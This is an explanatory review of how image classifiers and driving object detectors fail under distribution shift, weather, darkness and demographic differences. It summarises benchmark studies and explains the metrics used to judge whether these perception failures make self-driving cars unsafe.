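# Brittleness and bias in image recognition as test cases for self-driving cars

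## What does a self-driving car use image recognition for, and what do "brittle" and "biased" mean?

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes. The software works from a description of the car's surroundings, and image recognition supplies much of that description. An image recognition program learns from many labelled pictures and then identifies what a new picture contains. Self-driving cars use it to find pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and to read signs and traffic lights.

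Image recognition programs have two well-known weaknesses. They can do well on pictures like those they learned from but fail on others that a person would find just as easy, which researchers call brittleness. They can also miss some groups of people more often than others, which is a form of bias. Much of the evidence for both comes from running programs on stored pictures, without a car. Whether either weakness makes a car dangerous is a separate question, because a wrong output from one part (a component-level failure) may not make the whole car drive unsafely (a system-level failure).

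### One pedestrian, from camera to brakes

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb between two parked cars, 30 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. The car covers about 14 metres every second and needs roughly 14 metres of hard braking to stop on a dry road. That leaves about 16 metres, or a little over a second, for everything that has to happen before the brakes start to slow the car.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the conventional design as a pipeline of separate modules, each passing its output to the next. Cameras and other sensors collect raw data, and a localisation module works out where the car is, often using a detailed map. The perception module then searches each camera picture for objects. If it works, it draws a rectangle around the woman, labels it "person" and attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1.

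A single picture contains no motion, so the car next links the boxes from successive pictures into one moving object, a step called tracking. A common method, the Kalman filter, predicts where the box will be in the next picture, then takes a weighted average of that prediction and the new detection. After a few pictures, the track gives the woman's speed and direction. The prediction module projects her path several seconds ahead, the planning module computes a path and speed that keep the car clear of her, and the control module turns that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

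Errors pass down this chain and can shrink or grow on the way. If the detector misses the woman in one picture out of ten, the tracker can usually carry her across the gap. But if her box lands half a metre too far left in one picture and in the right place a tenth of a second later, the two boxes, taken at face value, imply that she is running sideways at 5 metres a second. A prediction based on that speed puts her in the wrong place. For this reason, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) argue in *How Do We Fail?* that checking each module separately is not enough.

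### End-to-end driving models

An end-to-end driving model replaces the hand-built chain with a single learned model that turns sensor data into a driving path or directly into commands. Developers train all of it together. When the model's driving differs from what they want, the training procedure traces the error back through every layer to the raw pictures and adjusts each layer a little. In principle, the model can then learn whatever internal description of the street is most useful for driving, even if it looks nothing like a list of boxes. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticizes conventional perception modules because they are trained towards detection scores that may have little to do with good planning.

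The same survey calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded, and it does cover rather different systems. Another review, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), distinguishes two kinds. Monolithic models go from sensor data to planning or control with no intermediate tasks, while modular ones keep detection, prediction and planning as recognisable parts but train them jointly. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met its safety bar at the scale it operates.

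Waymo's design is somewhere in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model that is trained as a whole but still produces an explicit list of objects and road features, with separate software checking each path the model proposes. By that description, Waymo and Tesla differ less than the public quarrel suggests, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* also argues.

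If a system produces boxes, testers can count the pedestrians it missed, but a monolithic model may produce no boxes, in which case testers can judge only how the car drives.

### What lidar and radar add

A camera records colour and fine detail, so the car uses it to read traffic lights and signs, but it needs an external light source and measures distance only indirectly. Lidar emits laser light and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from the reflections, so it works in the dark and measures distance accurately. Radar measures distance and speed, and Waymo (2026) relies on it in rain and snow, when a camera's view may be poor. If the camera software misses the woman between the parked cars, the lidar may still return a cluster of points about her size.

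Companies disagree about how much a car needs these extra sensors. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says flatly that cameras alone are not enough. Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras, and the company argues that enough driving data can make up for the missing sensors at a fraction of the hardware cost. Both companies are defending designs they already use. Lidar also works less well in bad weather. Delecki and colleagues note that rain, fog and snow shorten its range, make its distance measurements noisier and produce false reflections from particles in the air.

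A laboratory result about a camera-based detector therefore applies most directly to a car that relies only on cameras. If a car also has two other kinds of sensor, the result is a reason to check what those would have detected.

### Classifiers, detectors and the miss rate

Image recognition covers two kinds of program. An image classifier assigns one label, such as "street" or "bicycle", to a whole picture. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives it a label and a confidence score. Much of the research on brittleness concerns classifiers, but driving needs detectors, because the car's planning software needs a pedestrian's location to steer around them.

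Scoring a classifier is simple, since the label is either right or wrong. Scoring a detector also requires deciding how closely a box must fit. People draw a box by hand around every pedestrian in the test pictures, and the scoring program compares these boxes with the detector's. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A detection counts as a hit if this ratio is at least 50%.

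This rule is stricter than it sounds. Suppose the true box is 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detected box is the same size but sits 10 pixels too far to one side. The boxes share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the overlap is 67% and the woman counts as found. If the detected box is off by 20 pixels instead, the boxes share 3,000 pixels out of 7,000, or 43%. She then counts as missed, although the box still covers more than half of her and a planner might well have braked for it.

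A true box that no detection matches is a false negative, and a detection that matches no true box is a false positive. The badly placed box in the example therefore counts as two errors, a missed person and a report of somebody who is not there. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) also counts a second box on an already matched pedestrian as a false positive.

The miss rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number of objects present. Suppose a set of pictures contains 20 pedestrians and the detector returns 19 boxes, of which 17 match a pedestrian. The detector missed three of the 20 pedestrians, so its miss rate is 15%. The other two boxes are false positives, which don't affect the miss rate.

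The miss rate also depends on the confidence threshold below which testers normally discard boxes. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, repeat their counts at thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If a stricter threshold removes four of the 17 matching boxes, the miss rate rises from 15% to 35% with no change in the detector. Comparisons between two detectors mean little unless they use the same threshold and count the same pedestrians.

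### Distribution shift, brittleness and bias

Distribution shift is a difference between the pictures a system was trained on and the pictures it processes in use. If a detector was trained only on pictures of dry, sunny streets, driving in snow is a distribution shift. The term describes only the pictures, so the detector may still work well despite the shift.

Brittleness is a large loss of accuracy after a change that would hardly trouble a person. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the word for failures under shifts that humans do not find challenging. A detector is brittle if a few raindrops on the camera cover make it miss a pedestrian whom any passenger would spot at once in the same picture. If the fog is so thick that the passenger cannot find her either, missing her is still a failure,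 and perhaps just as dangerous, but it is not brittleness.

Bias here means a systematic difference in error rates between groups of people, objects or places. A detector is biased against wheelchair users if it misses them more often than people on foot at the same distance and in the same light. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares miss rates to assess group fairness, which means that a model treats different groups equally. The difference is naturally measured in percentage points, so miss rates of 10% and 40% are 30 percentage points apart. False positives can't be compared between groups of people in this way, because a box drawn around a lamp post doesn't belong to any group.

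How much brittleness or bias matters for a particular car depends on its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light in which the system is meant to work. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry from the British standards body BSI, takes its definition from the engineering association SAE International and includes restrictions on weather, place and time of day among its examples. NIST, the American standards institute, says that industry and government broadly accept the concept. A detector that fails in snow is a smaller worry for a robotaxi service that stops when it snows, provided the service can tell in time that snow has begun. If a service runs all evening, a failure at dusk is within its domain.

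### Why a good average is not enough

The standard way to test a recognition program is to set aside a random part of the picture collection before training and score the program on it afterwards. The test pictures are new to the program but have the same general characteristics as the training pictures. A good score helps predict the program's average performance on more pictures from the same source, but a program can score well and still have all three problems.

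An overall miss rate can hide bias against a small group. Children made up about 3% of the pedestrians whom Li and colleagues labelled by age. If a detector missed 97 of 970 adults and 12 of 30 children, its miss rate would be 10% for adults and 40% for children. The overall rate would be 10.9%, close to the rate for adults.

Failures in rare conditions likewise have little or no effect on the overall score. If 10 of 1,000 pedestrians stand in fog and the detector misses all 10, they add at most one percentage point to the overall miss rate. If the collection contains no fog, failures in fog add nothing. Brittleness is even harder to spot because the collection contains each scene only as the camera recorded it, so a tester can't learn from the score what would have happened with a raindrop on the lens.

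D'Amour and colleagues report that one training procedure can produce many different models that get the same score on the ordinary test, though some rely on sensible cues and others on accidental patterns in the picture collection. Developers can't use that test to distinguish between them, so which model they end up with is partly luck.

### Stress tests

A stress test varies one condition to see whether performance holds. D'Amour and colleagues use the term a little more broadly, for any evaluation on specially designed inputs, and describe three forms. Testers can split an ordinary test set by some feature, such as age, and score the program on each part. They can score it on a set of pictures that differs from the training set in a known way. Or they can test it on matched pairs, each made up of a picture and a copy with a single change.

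Comparing matched pairs of pictures takes the most work and gives the most detail. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 100 pedestrians in the original pictures and 14 after the testers add artificial rain. The totals differ by only four, but the pairs might show that the detector missed 12 people it had found before and found 8 it had missed. The rain would then have changed the result for 20 pedestrians, making the detector far less stable than the totals suggest.

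*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) applies the same idea to a whole car. It uses pairs of routes in a driving simulator, with the same road and traffic but one deliberate change, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian. It scores the driving, not the intermediate detections.

Tests of driving have a difficulty that tests on pictures don't, because a car's actions affect what happens next. An open-loop test runs the software on recorded data, so if it brakes late for the woman at the kerb, the recording carries on unchanged. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what its sensors pick up next and other road users can react, so a late decision can end in a simulated collision. Open-loop tests are adequate for counting a detector's misses but give limited insight into planning. Closed-loop tests usually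 need a simulator, which may not closely resemble a real street, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results carry over directly to real roads.

Drawing a conclusion about a car from a weakness in its detector takes a documented failure, a test scenario built from it, and a judgement of how dangerous the failure is in that scenario. Suppose a detector tends to miss people half hidden behind parked cars. The scenario, first written in words and later with exact values, is the woman at the kerb, 30 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h. The judgement of danger can draw on criticality metrics, which measure how close a situation or an error comes to causing a collision, but here simple arithmetic is enough for a rough judgement. If the detector loses her for a tenth of a second, the car uses up about 1.4 of its 16 spare metres, but if it loses her for a second and a half and no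 other sensor picks her up, the car cannot stop in time.

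## How do image classifiers fail when pictures differ from their training data?

Most research on brittleness has used image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories that range from dog breeds to school buses. Researchers train a classifier on about 1.2 million of these photographs, test it on a separate 50,000, and report its top-1 accuracy, the share of test pictures for which its highest-scoring label is correct. AlexNet, which set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, scores 56.5%. The best networks of 2018 scored about 83%.

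In 2018 and 2019, several groups tested how much of this progress held when pictures differed from the training data. Their scores are out of date because much larger networks trained on far more pictures have since outperformed the ones they tested, but their experiments are still the clearest account of how classifiers fail. All of them examined failures of the classifier alone, and none involved a car.

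### New photographs from the same source

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on 10,000 new photographs chosen to match the original data as closely as possible. The pictures came from Flickr, the photo-sharing site used for the original collection, and were uploaded at around the same time. Paid workers checked the labels under the original instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field.

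Chance can't explain a gap of that size, since with 10,000 pictures it moves a score by about one point either way. A more worrying possibility was that developers had tuned their networks on the same 50,000 test pictures for so long that the scores had become inflated. In that case the latest networks, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. In fact they lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues found that a simple line describes the results:

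new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A network that scored 60% on the old test should get 46.4% on the new pictures, a loss of 13.6 points, while one that scored 80% should get 68.6%, a loss of 11.4. The remaining explanation for the drop was the pictures themselves. When the researchers rebuilt the test from only the easiest photographs in their pool, networks scored almost exactly as they had on the original test, so a small difference in how people select pictures can change accuracy by more than ten points.

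Wrong labels may explain part of the drop. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet test pictures and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. They also estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 newer photographs have wrong labels. If that estimate is right, wrong labels could account for roughly four of the lost percentage points, because a classifier gets no credit for correctly labelling a mislabelled picture. They made the estimate by counting how often two strong models agreed with each other but disagreed with the official label. This method assumes that the two models make no more mistakes on the newer photographs than on the old ones, which is what the newer photographs were meant to test.

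### Noise, blur and weather added by software

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which tests classifiers on damaged copies of the original test pictures. It applies 15 kinds of damage, including motion blur, fog, frost, sensor noise and heavy JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Each copy shows the same object as the original, so any loss of accuracy comes from the damage.

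ImageNet-C results usually appear as a "mean corruption error", which is easy to mistake for an error rate. For each of the 15 kinds of damage, the tester adds up a network's error rates at the five levels and divides the total by AlexNet's. The score is the average of these 15 ratios as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100.

A network can make fewer errors than AlexNet on foggy pictures because it recognises objects better in general, even if it copes with fog no better. Suppose a new network gets 20% of clear pictures wrong, and 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% wrong as fog thickens. AlexNet gets 40% of clear pictures wrong, and 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100% wrong in the same fog. The foggy error rates total 300 for the new network and 400 for AlexNet, so the new network scores 75 and looks more robust. But fog adds an average of 40 percentage points to both networks' error rates.

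Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same with real networks. ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, had little more than half of AlexNet's error rate on clean pictures (23.9% against 43.5%), yet its mean corruption error was 76.7. It improved most on brightness changes (57) and least on frosted-glass blur (89). Once they subtracted each network's errors on clean pictures, robustness had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. The test's fog and snow are computer-generated effects added to photographs of all kinds of objects, so the scores are weak evidence of how networks would perform in real weather on a real street.

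### Household objects in odd positions

People tend to photograph a chair upright, from the front, in a room where chairs belong. To avoid these habits in *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app assigned each person one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, so a chair might be photographed on its back on a bathroom floor. The researchers checked almost 96,000 pictures by hand and kept 50,000, showing 313 kinds of object.

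ImageNet has categories for 113 of these kinds. Six well-known classifiers scored 40 to 45 points lower on those than on ImageNet. In a preliminary check, seven people named the objects correctly about 95% of the time. The drop therefore fits the definition of brittleness better than most results of the period, though some pictures were hard for people too.

Because the app chose every condition at random, Barbu and colleagues could measure the effect of each one separately. The accuracy of one classifier, ResNet-152, differed by about 15 percentage points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between the best and worst rotations, and 15 between the best and worst camera angles. Restricting the test to favourable conditions restored most of the lost accuracy. Retraining the network's last layer on ObjectNet pictures helped less. Accuracy rose from 29% to 45% with 16 pictures of each object,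 and only to 50% with 64.

*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that Barbu and colleagues tested the classifiers on whole scenes, although ImageNet had trained them on single objects. Other things in the room might then have caused some of the errors, which is a fair reason to doubt the full drop of 40 to 45 points. This explains the effect of rotation less well, since the clutter in a room stays the same whichever way up the chair is.

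### Vehicles in unusual poses

ObjectNet contains no cars or trucks, which are hard to photograph indoors at unusual angles. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used computer graphics instead. They rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects found on and around roads, including school buses, fire trucks and traffic lights, at random angles and distances against a plain background. To check the renderings, they first showed the objects from ordinary viewpoints. Google's Inception-v3 classifier labelled 83% of those images correctly, slightly more than of real ImageNet photographs. In random poses, it labelled the median object correctly only 3.09% of the time.

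That number overstates the danger for driving, because the random poses include buses standing on their front ends and trucks so far away that they fill a small patch of the picture, and a car will encounter few of these. Small changes are more troubling, since turning an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could make a correct label wrong. Some of the odd poses do occur on roads when vehicles roll over in crashes, and Inception-v3 also failed on real photographs of vehicles in such positions.

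Alcorn and colleagues then ran the misread drawings through YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different set of pictures. It failed on 75.5% of the drawings. This is some of the most direct evidence that detectors of the time shared the weaknesses of classifiers. How much this matters to a car depends on the kind of failure. If the detector draws a good box around an overturned bus but labels it a boat, the planning software still has an obstacle to avoid, but if it draws no box, the car needs another sensor to detect the bus.

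Adding the misread poses to the training pictures did not make the network generalise well to other 3D models of the same kinds of object.

### Texture, background and other shortcuts

A classifier learns whatever patterns predict the labels in its training pictures. Some of these patterns, which researchers call shortcuts, don't hold more widely. A classifier that uses shortcuts can score well on ordinary test pictures, where the same patterns hold, but fail on pictures where they don't.

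The best-known failure is relying on texture instead of shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested classifiers on pictures in which the two disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People generally go by the shape. For the cat picture, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" 63.9% of its confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three labels. The researchers then trained the same kind of network on a version of ImageNet with altered visual styles, which made texture a poor guide to the label, and this network relied on shape. The preference for texture therefore comes from the training pictures rather than the network's design.

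Classifiers can also use the background as a shortcut. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used pictures from 20 camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. Every picture from one trap has the same scenery. The researchers trained programs on animals from some locations and tested them at others. The programs performed poorly at the new locations, and performance dropped more for classifiers than for detectors. One plausible reason is that a detector's training data mark where the animal is, which makes the scenery less useful as a clue. Lighting also differs between locations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of background.

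Volkov and colleagues studied the same question by removing the surroundings. EVA-02, one of the strongest ImageNet classifiers, scored 91.4% on whole pictures and 58.0% on tight cutouts of every labelled object. This gap doesn't measure the effect of surroundings alone, because many of the cutouts are small and a whole picture counts as correct if the classifier names any of the objects in it. When the researchers widened each cutout as far as they could without including another labelled object, accuracy was 77.8%, so surroundings clearly help. People use them too, but relying on them becomes a fault when an object appears somewhere unusual.

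Image classifiers sometimes fail for no identifiable reason. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) used an image generator that turns a long list of numbers into a picture. They trained classifiers on pictures from one part of the range of possible lists and tested them on pictures from further and further away. The pictures looked much the same to a person, but accuracy fell steadily. Doubling the number of training pictures barely changed the rate of decline. Randomly altering the training pictures (a routine technique called augmentation) helped, but the classifiers still lost around ten points of accuracy. The pictures were only 32 or 64 pixels across, so the size of the loss may be different for a car's camera.

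Shortcuts also help to explain why models with equal scores on an ordinary test can differ under stress, as D'Amour and colleagues found. They trained copies of one network that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but their scores varied much more on some of the damaged pictures in ImageNet-C. If shape and texture both predict the label in training, different copies can rely on them to different degrees. Testing one copy for robustness therefore doesn't establish how robust the network will be after a developer retrains it.

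### Small orange minivans in the snow

The experiments described so far changed one thing at a time, or many things at random. Some failures appear only when several particular features coincide, and a collection of real photographs may contain few or no examples of that combination. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues used generated pictures to look for such cases in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*. Most of the team worked at Bosch, a major supplier of car parts.

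The researchers listed viewpoints, sizes, colours, kinds of weather and backgrounds for a minivan. These allowed 18,720 combinations, too many to test, so they chose 1,230 that together included every possible trio of values. If a classifier failed on, say, orange minivans in snow seen from behind, at least one of the chosen combinations would contain all three features. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 16 pictures of each chosen combination, ran several classifiers on the pictures, and ranked the combinations by each classifier's confidence in a particular wrong label.

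For the label "snowplow", one of the worst combinations was a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. VGG16, an older network, labelled 25% of such pictures as snowplows. The newer ConvNeXt-B did so for only 1% of the same pictures, which suggests that the generator had drawn minivans correctly. With a third network, ViT-B/16, changing only one of size, colour, weather or background produced at most 3% snowplow labels, but changing all four produced 30%. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are orange and appear in front of snowy forests more often than minivans do, and that a snowplow's plough isn't visible from behind.

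The researchers also found 16 real photographs that fitted the description. Each classifier labelled between six and eight of them as snowplows, so the error is not limited to generated pictures. ConvNeXt-B misclassified 1% of the generated minivans but six of the 16 real ones. Sixteen hand-picked photographs are too few to give a reliable rate, but the gap is a reason not to use error rates on generated pictures to predict those on real ones.

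This error would probably do little harm in traffic, because a car should avoid hitting either a minivan or a snowplow. The method matters more than this one error because it can find combinations of features that nobody has photographed, provided that someone thinks to list the right features and the generator can draw them.

### Differences between countries, incomes and people

A classifier can also work better in some homes than in others. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, De Vries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested publicly available recognition systems on photographs of household items from many countries. The systems did worse on items from places with low household incomes. The researchers attributed this mainly to differences in how the same product looks from country to country, as with dish soap, and in where it appears, such as a toothbrush kept outside a bathroom.

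These are the same texture and background problems, but here the errors affect some people more than others. If most of the toothbrushes in a training collection are in tiled bathrooms, a network can learn to use the tiles to recognize toothbrushes, and it will then work less well for families without tiled bathrooms. This is bias, even if nobody intended it and the network's average score is high.

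Metzen and colleagues also used their search on pictures of people, varying age, gender, region, hair and background. One network labelled 25% of generated pictures of old African men with long hair as apes, and a larger network of the same design did so for 3% of the same pictures. The first network did not make this degrading error on pictures generated from a neutral description. Image generators are also biased and may draw some groups badly or not at all, so this kind of search can miss groups that a classifier handles poorly. A detector that misses a pedestrian assigns no label, so whether detectors miss some pedestrians more often than others is a separate question.

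### What newer models do better

Newer classifiers train on billions of pictures gathered from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that such collections already contain plenty of blurred, foggy and badly compressed photographs. Scores on the older ImageNet-C test have risen and levelled off, but a high score may now mean only that the model has trained on similar damage. That may be good enough for a carmaker worried about fog, but it is less reassuring about conditions missing from the training data.

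To test image classifiers on unfamiliar distortions, researchers created six that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with pasted image patches, or "stickers". They tested 58 models and 19 people, who had two and a half seconds to look at each picture. The best models matched or beat the best person on nearly every distortion, whereas a few years earlier people were far ahead. One strong model that labelled 99.8% of clean pictures correctly got only 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on stickers, partly because the researchers made the hardest versions nearly impossible. People also struggled with the stickers, so failing on them does not show that a model is brittle.

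Models and people still fail on different pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues measured how much the mistakes of models and people overlap, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means mistakes on exactly the same pictures. The models scored between 0 and 0.4 against people. A model can therefore be as accurate as a person overall and still be brittle, failing on pictures that people find easy. The models also differed from one another far more on this test than on older ones such as ImageNet-C, so a developer comparing their ImageNet-C scores would learn little about how they handle unfamiliar pictures.

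Vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and produce a written answer, show a similar mixture. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families with 133 kinds and levels of distortion. On a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, most mild distortions lowered scores by a point or less. Strong brightness changes, which look dramatic to a person, lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while mild frosted-glass blur, which looks almost harmless, lowered them by 8.1. Frosted glass was also the distortion on which ResNet-50 had improved least in 2019.

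The worst distortions, which stretched or resampled the picture, lowered scores by up to 34 points. These losses are more serious than they look, because a model can guess many of the answers from the question alone. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% with the picture and 42.0% without it, a difference of 48.2 points. The worst distortion for this model lowered its score by 30.2 points, which is 63% of the benefit of having the picture. The largest Qwen model had a bigger worst-case loss than the smallest, so size did not protect against these distortions. All of these models are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, which may well do better.

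Unusual styles seem to cause less trouble than before. Volkov and colleagues compared models' accuracy on ImageNet pictures in general with their accuracy on those that show an object as a toy, drawing or other imitation. GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 were one to three percentage points less accurate on the imitations, while EfficientNetV2, a conventional classifier, was nearly ten points less accurate. There were only 410 such pictures, so the smaller losses could be due to chance. The general-purpose models were also less accurate to begin with. On the corrected labels, GPT-5.4 scored 77.6% over all the pictures and EVA-02 scored 91.4%, so the model least affected by a change of style isn't necessarily the most accurate overall.

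Image classifiers still have trouble with orientation. Saxena and colleagues found that turning a picture upside down hurt performance more than 39 of the 42 distortions did at their highest severity. An upside-down picture is only a rough substitute for the overturned vehicles in Alcorn and colleagues' experiment, because a truck on its roof still has the road below it and the sky above.

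## How do driving detectors fail in bad weather, at night and in unfamiliar places?

Object detectors share many of the weaknesses of image classifiers. In an early test on street scenes, noise, blur and artificial weather cut a standard detector's score by two thirds. Some newer systems' scores drop very little in simulated weather, partly because the systems have trained on it, but cars on sale still have trouble detecting pedestrians in the dark.

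A detector can also fail on a clear picture. The object may be of a kind it wasn't trained on, such as a mattress on a motorway. A familiar kind of object may look unusual, like a pedestrian in reflective clothing. Or the car may be in a country with unfamiliar signs and vehicles. Degraded pictures are easier to study than these problems, because software can add fog to an existing recording but can't change the country where it was filmed.

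Most tests of driving detectors report average precision instead of a miss rate. To compute it, the tester sorts a detector's boxes by confidence and works down the list, tracking the share of boxes so far that are correct and the share of real objects found. Average precision is the average of the first share as the second rises from zero to 100%. A perfect detector scores 100. Missed objects, false positives and badly placed boxes all lower the score, so a fall from 40 to 20 doesn't mean that the detector misses twice as many pedestrians. Datasets also differ in how closely a box must fit an object to count as correct, which makes their scores hard to compare.

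### Damaged street scenes

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) tested detectors on images damaged in the 15 ways used in ImageNet-C. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, kept 60% of its score on fairly simple everyday photographs but only 33% on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, where it fell from 36.4 to 12.2. Street scenes contain many small objects, which leave a detector few pixels to work with.

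Detectors with better networks scored higher, but they did not lose fewer points when images were damaged. A larger image-processing network raised Faster R-CNN's score on undamaged everyday photographs from 36.3 to 41.3, but its score fell by about 18 points on damaged ones with either network. Hendrycks and Dietterich had found much the same with classifiers.

Reliance on texture also carries over to driving detectors. Michaelis and colleagues trained a detector on the original pictures plus copies repainted in various artists' styles, which made texture a less reliable clue. Its score on damaged Cityscapes pictures rose from 12.2 to 17.2, with almost no loss on clean ones. This reliance explains part of the problem, but the detector still scored less than half as well on damaged pictures as on clean ones.

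Real weather did less harm than artificial damage, though the researchers could test only mild weather. A detector trained on clear-weather driving footage scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. The rain score is weak evidence that the detector copes with rain, since many of the "rainy" pictures show only wet roads. Darkness did more harm than rain or snow. A detector trained on daytime pictures scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night.

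The fog images came from a simulation of how fog scatters light. In the densest version, the share of an object's light that reaches a camera *d* metres away is e^(−0.02*d*), or about 37% at 50 metres. A person could still make out a car at that distance, but the detector's score fell from 36.4 to 18.7, which fits the definition of brittleness.

### Camera and lidar in simulated weather

Later tests also cover lidar. *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, corrupted versions of three well-known driving datasets. Together they include 27 kinds of corruption to camera images and lidar data, from snow to sensor faults. Detectors for these datasets have to locate each object in three dimensions, which is harder than drawing a box on an image.

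Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, report recent results on these tests. They compare their own system, RoboDistill, which combines camera and lidar, with several older ones. These are average precision scores on nuScenes-C:

| Simulated condition | BEVFormer (camera) | CenterPoint (lidar) | RoboDistill (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
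| No damage | 41.7 | 59.3 | 70.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 69.0 |
| Rain | 25.0 | 56.1 | 68.8 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 68.0 |
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 68.6 |

Snow nearly disabled the camera detector but barely affected the lidar one. In fog, the lidar detector's score fell by more points than the camera's, and strong sunlight affected only lidar. The comparison is rough because the test grades each condition's severity from 1 to 5, not in millimetres of snow or metres of visibility, so level 3 fog for the camera may not match level 3 fog for lidar.

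RoboDistill seems almost immune to weather, but its image-processing part was trained on the same 27 kinds of damage used in the test. Song and colleagues also tested a version without that training. On KITTI-C, where the system detects only cars, it scored 56.8 in rain without the training and 86.8 with it, so having two kinds of sensor was clearly not enough there. On nuScenes-C the scores in rain were much closer, at 66.2 and 68.8, so the value of the training depends heavily on the dataset.

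The practice also helped the camera on its own. RoboDistill's camera-only version scored 51.0 in snow, compared with BEVFormer's 5.7, so the snowy pictures must still contain most of the information a detector needs. But the system may have learned to handle one program's artificial snow, and real snow also sticks to lenses and hides lane markings. The 27 kinds of damage also don't include smoke or floodwater, which have caused trouble for robotaxis.

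*Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes the DENSE dataset, which was recorded over more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe and includes real fog with visibility between 20 and 100 metres. Even a human driver doing 50 km/h could not stop in time for a pedestrian first seen at 20 metres, so the sensible remedy may be to slow down or stay off the road.

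Weather can also cause errors in the software that uses the detector's output. Delecki and colleagues added simulated rain to lidar recordings of 123 scenes from nuScenes and searched for rain patterns that would cause serious errors. They counted an error as serious if the system lost track of a vehicle, placed it more than 2 metres off, or predicted its future position more than 15 metres wrong. The search found such errors in 32% of scenes with rain of 5 to 15 mm an hour, and in 51% with 20 to 40 mm. Because the search deliberately looked for bad cases, these figures don't measure how often ordinary rain would cause such errors.

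In a simpler experiment, the researchers deleted individual lidar points from one car. Removing 15 points from the car's front at the wrong moment changed the detector's estimate of its heading by almost 180 degrees, and the system then predicted that the car would drive in the opposite direction. A miss rate would not capture this error, because the detector still found the car.

### Flashing emergency lights

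Flashing emergency lights intermittently degrade a camera's image. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested four freely available detectors on video of a Honda Civic fitted with red and blue emergency lights, filmed with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that the Civic was a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it fluctuated, and in three of the detectors it fell below 0.4. One detector's confidence was 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

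When one set of lights flashed about 1.3 times a second, the confidence scores of all four detectors rose and fell at the same rate. Each cycle lasts about three quarters of a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 21 metres. Tracking software can usually compensate when a detector misses an object in an occasional frame, but none of the three tracking programs Feldman and colleagues tried made up for the lost detections.

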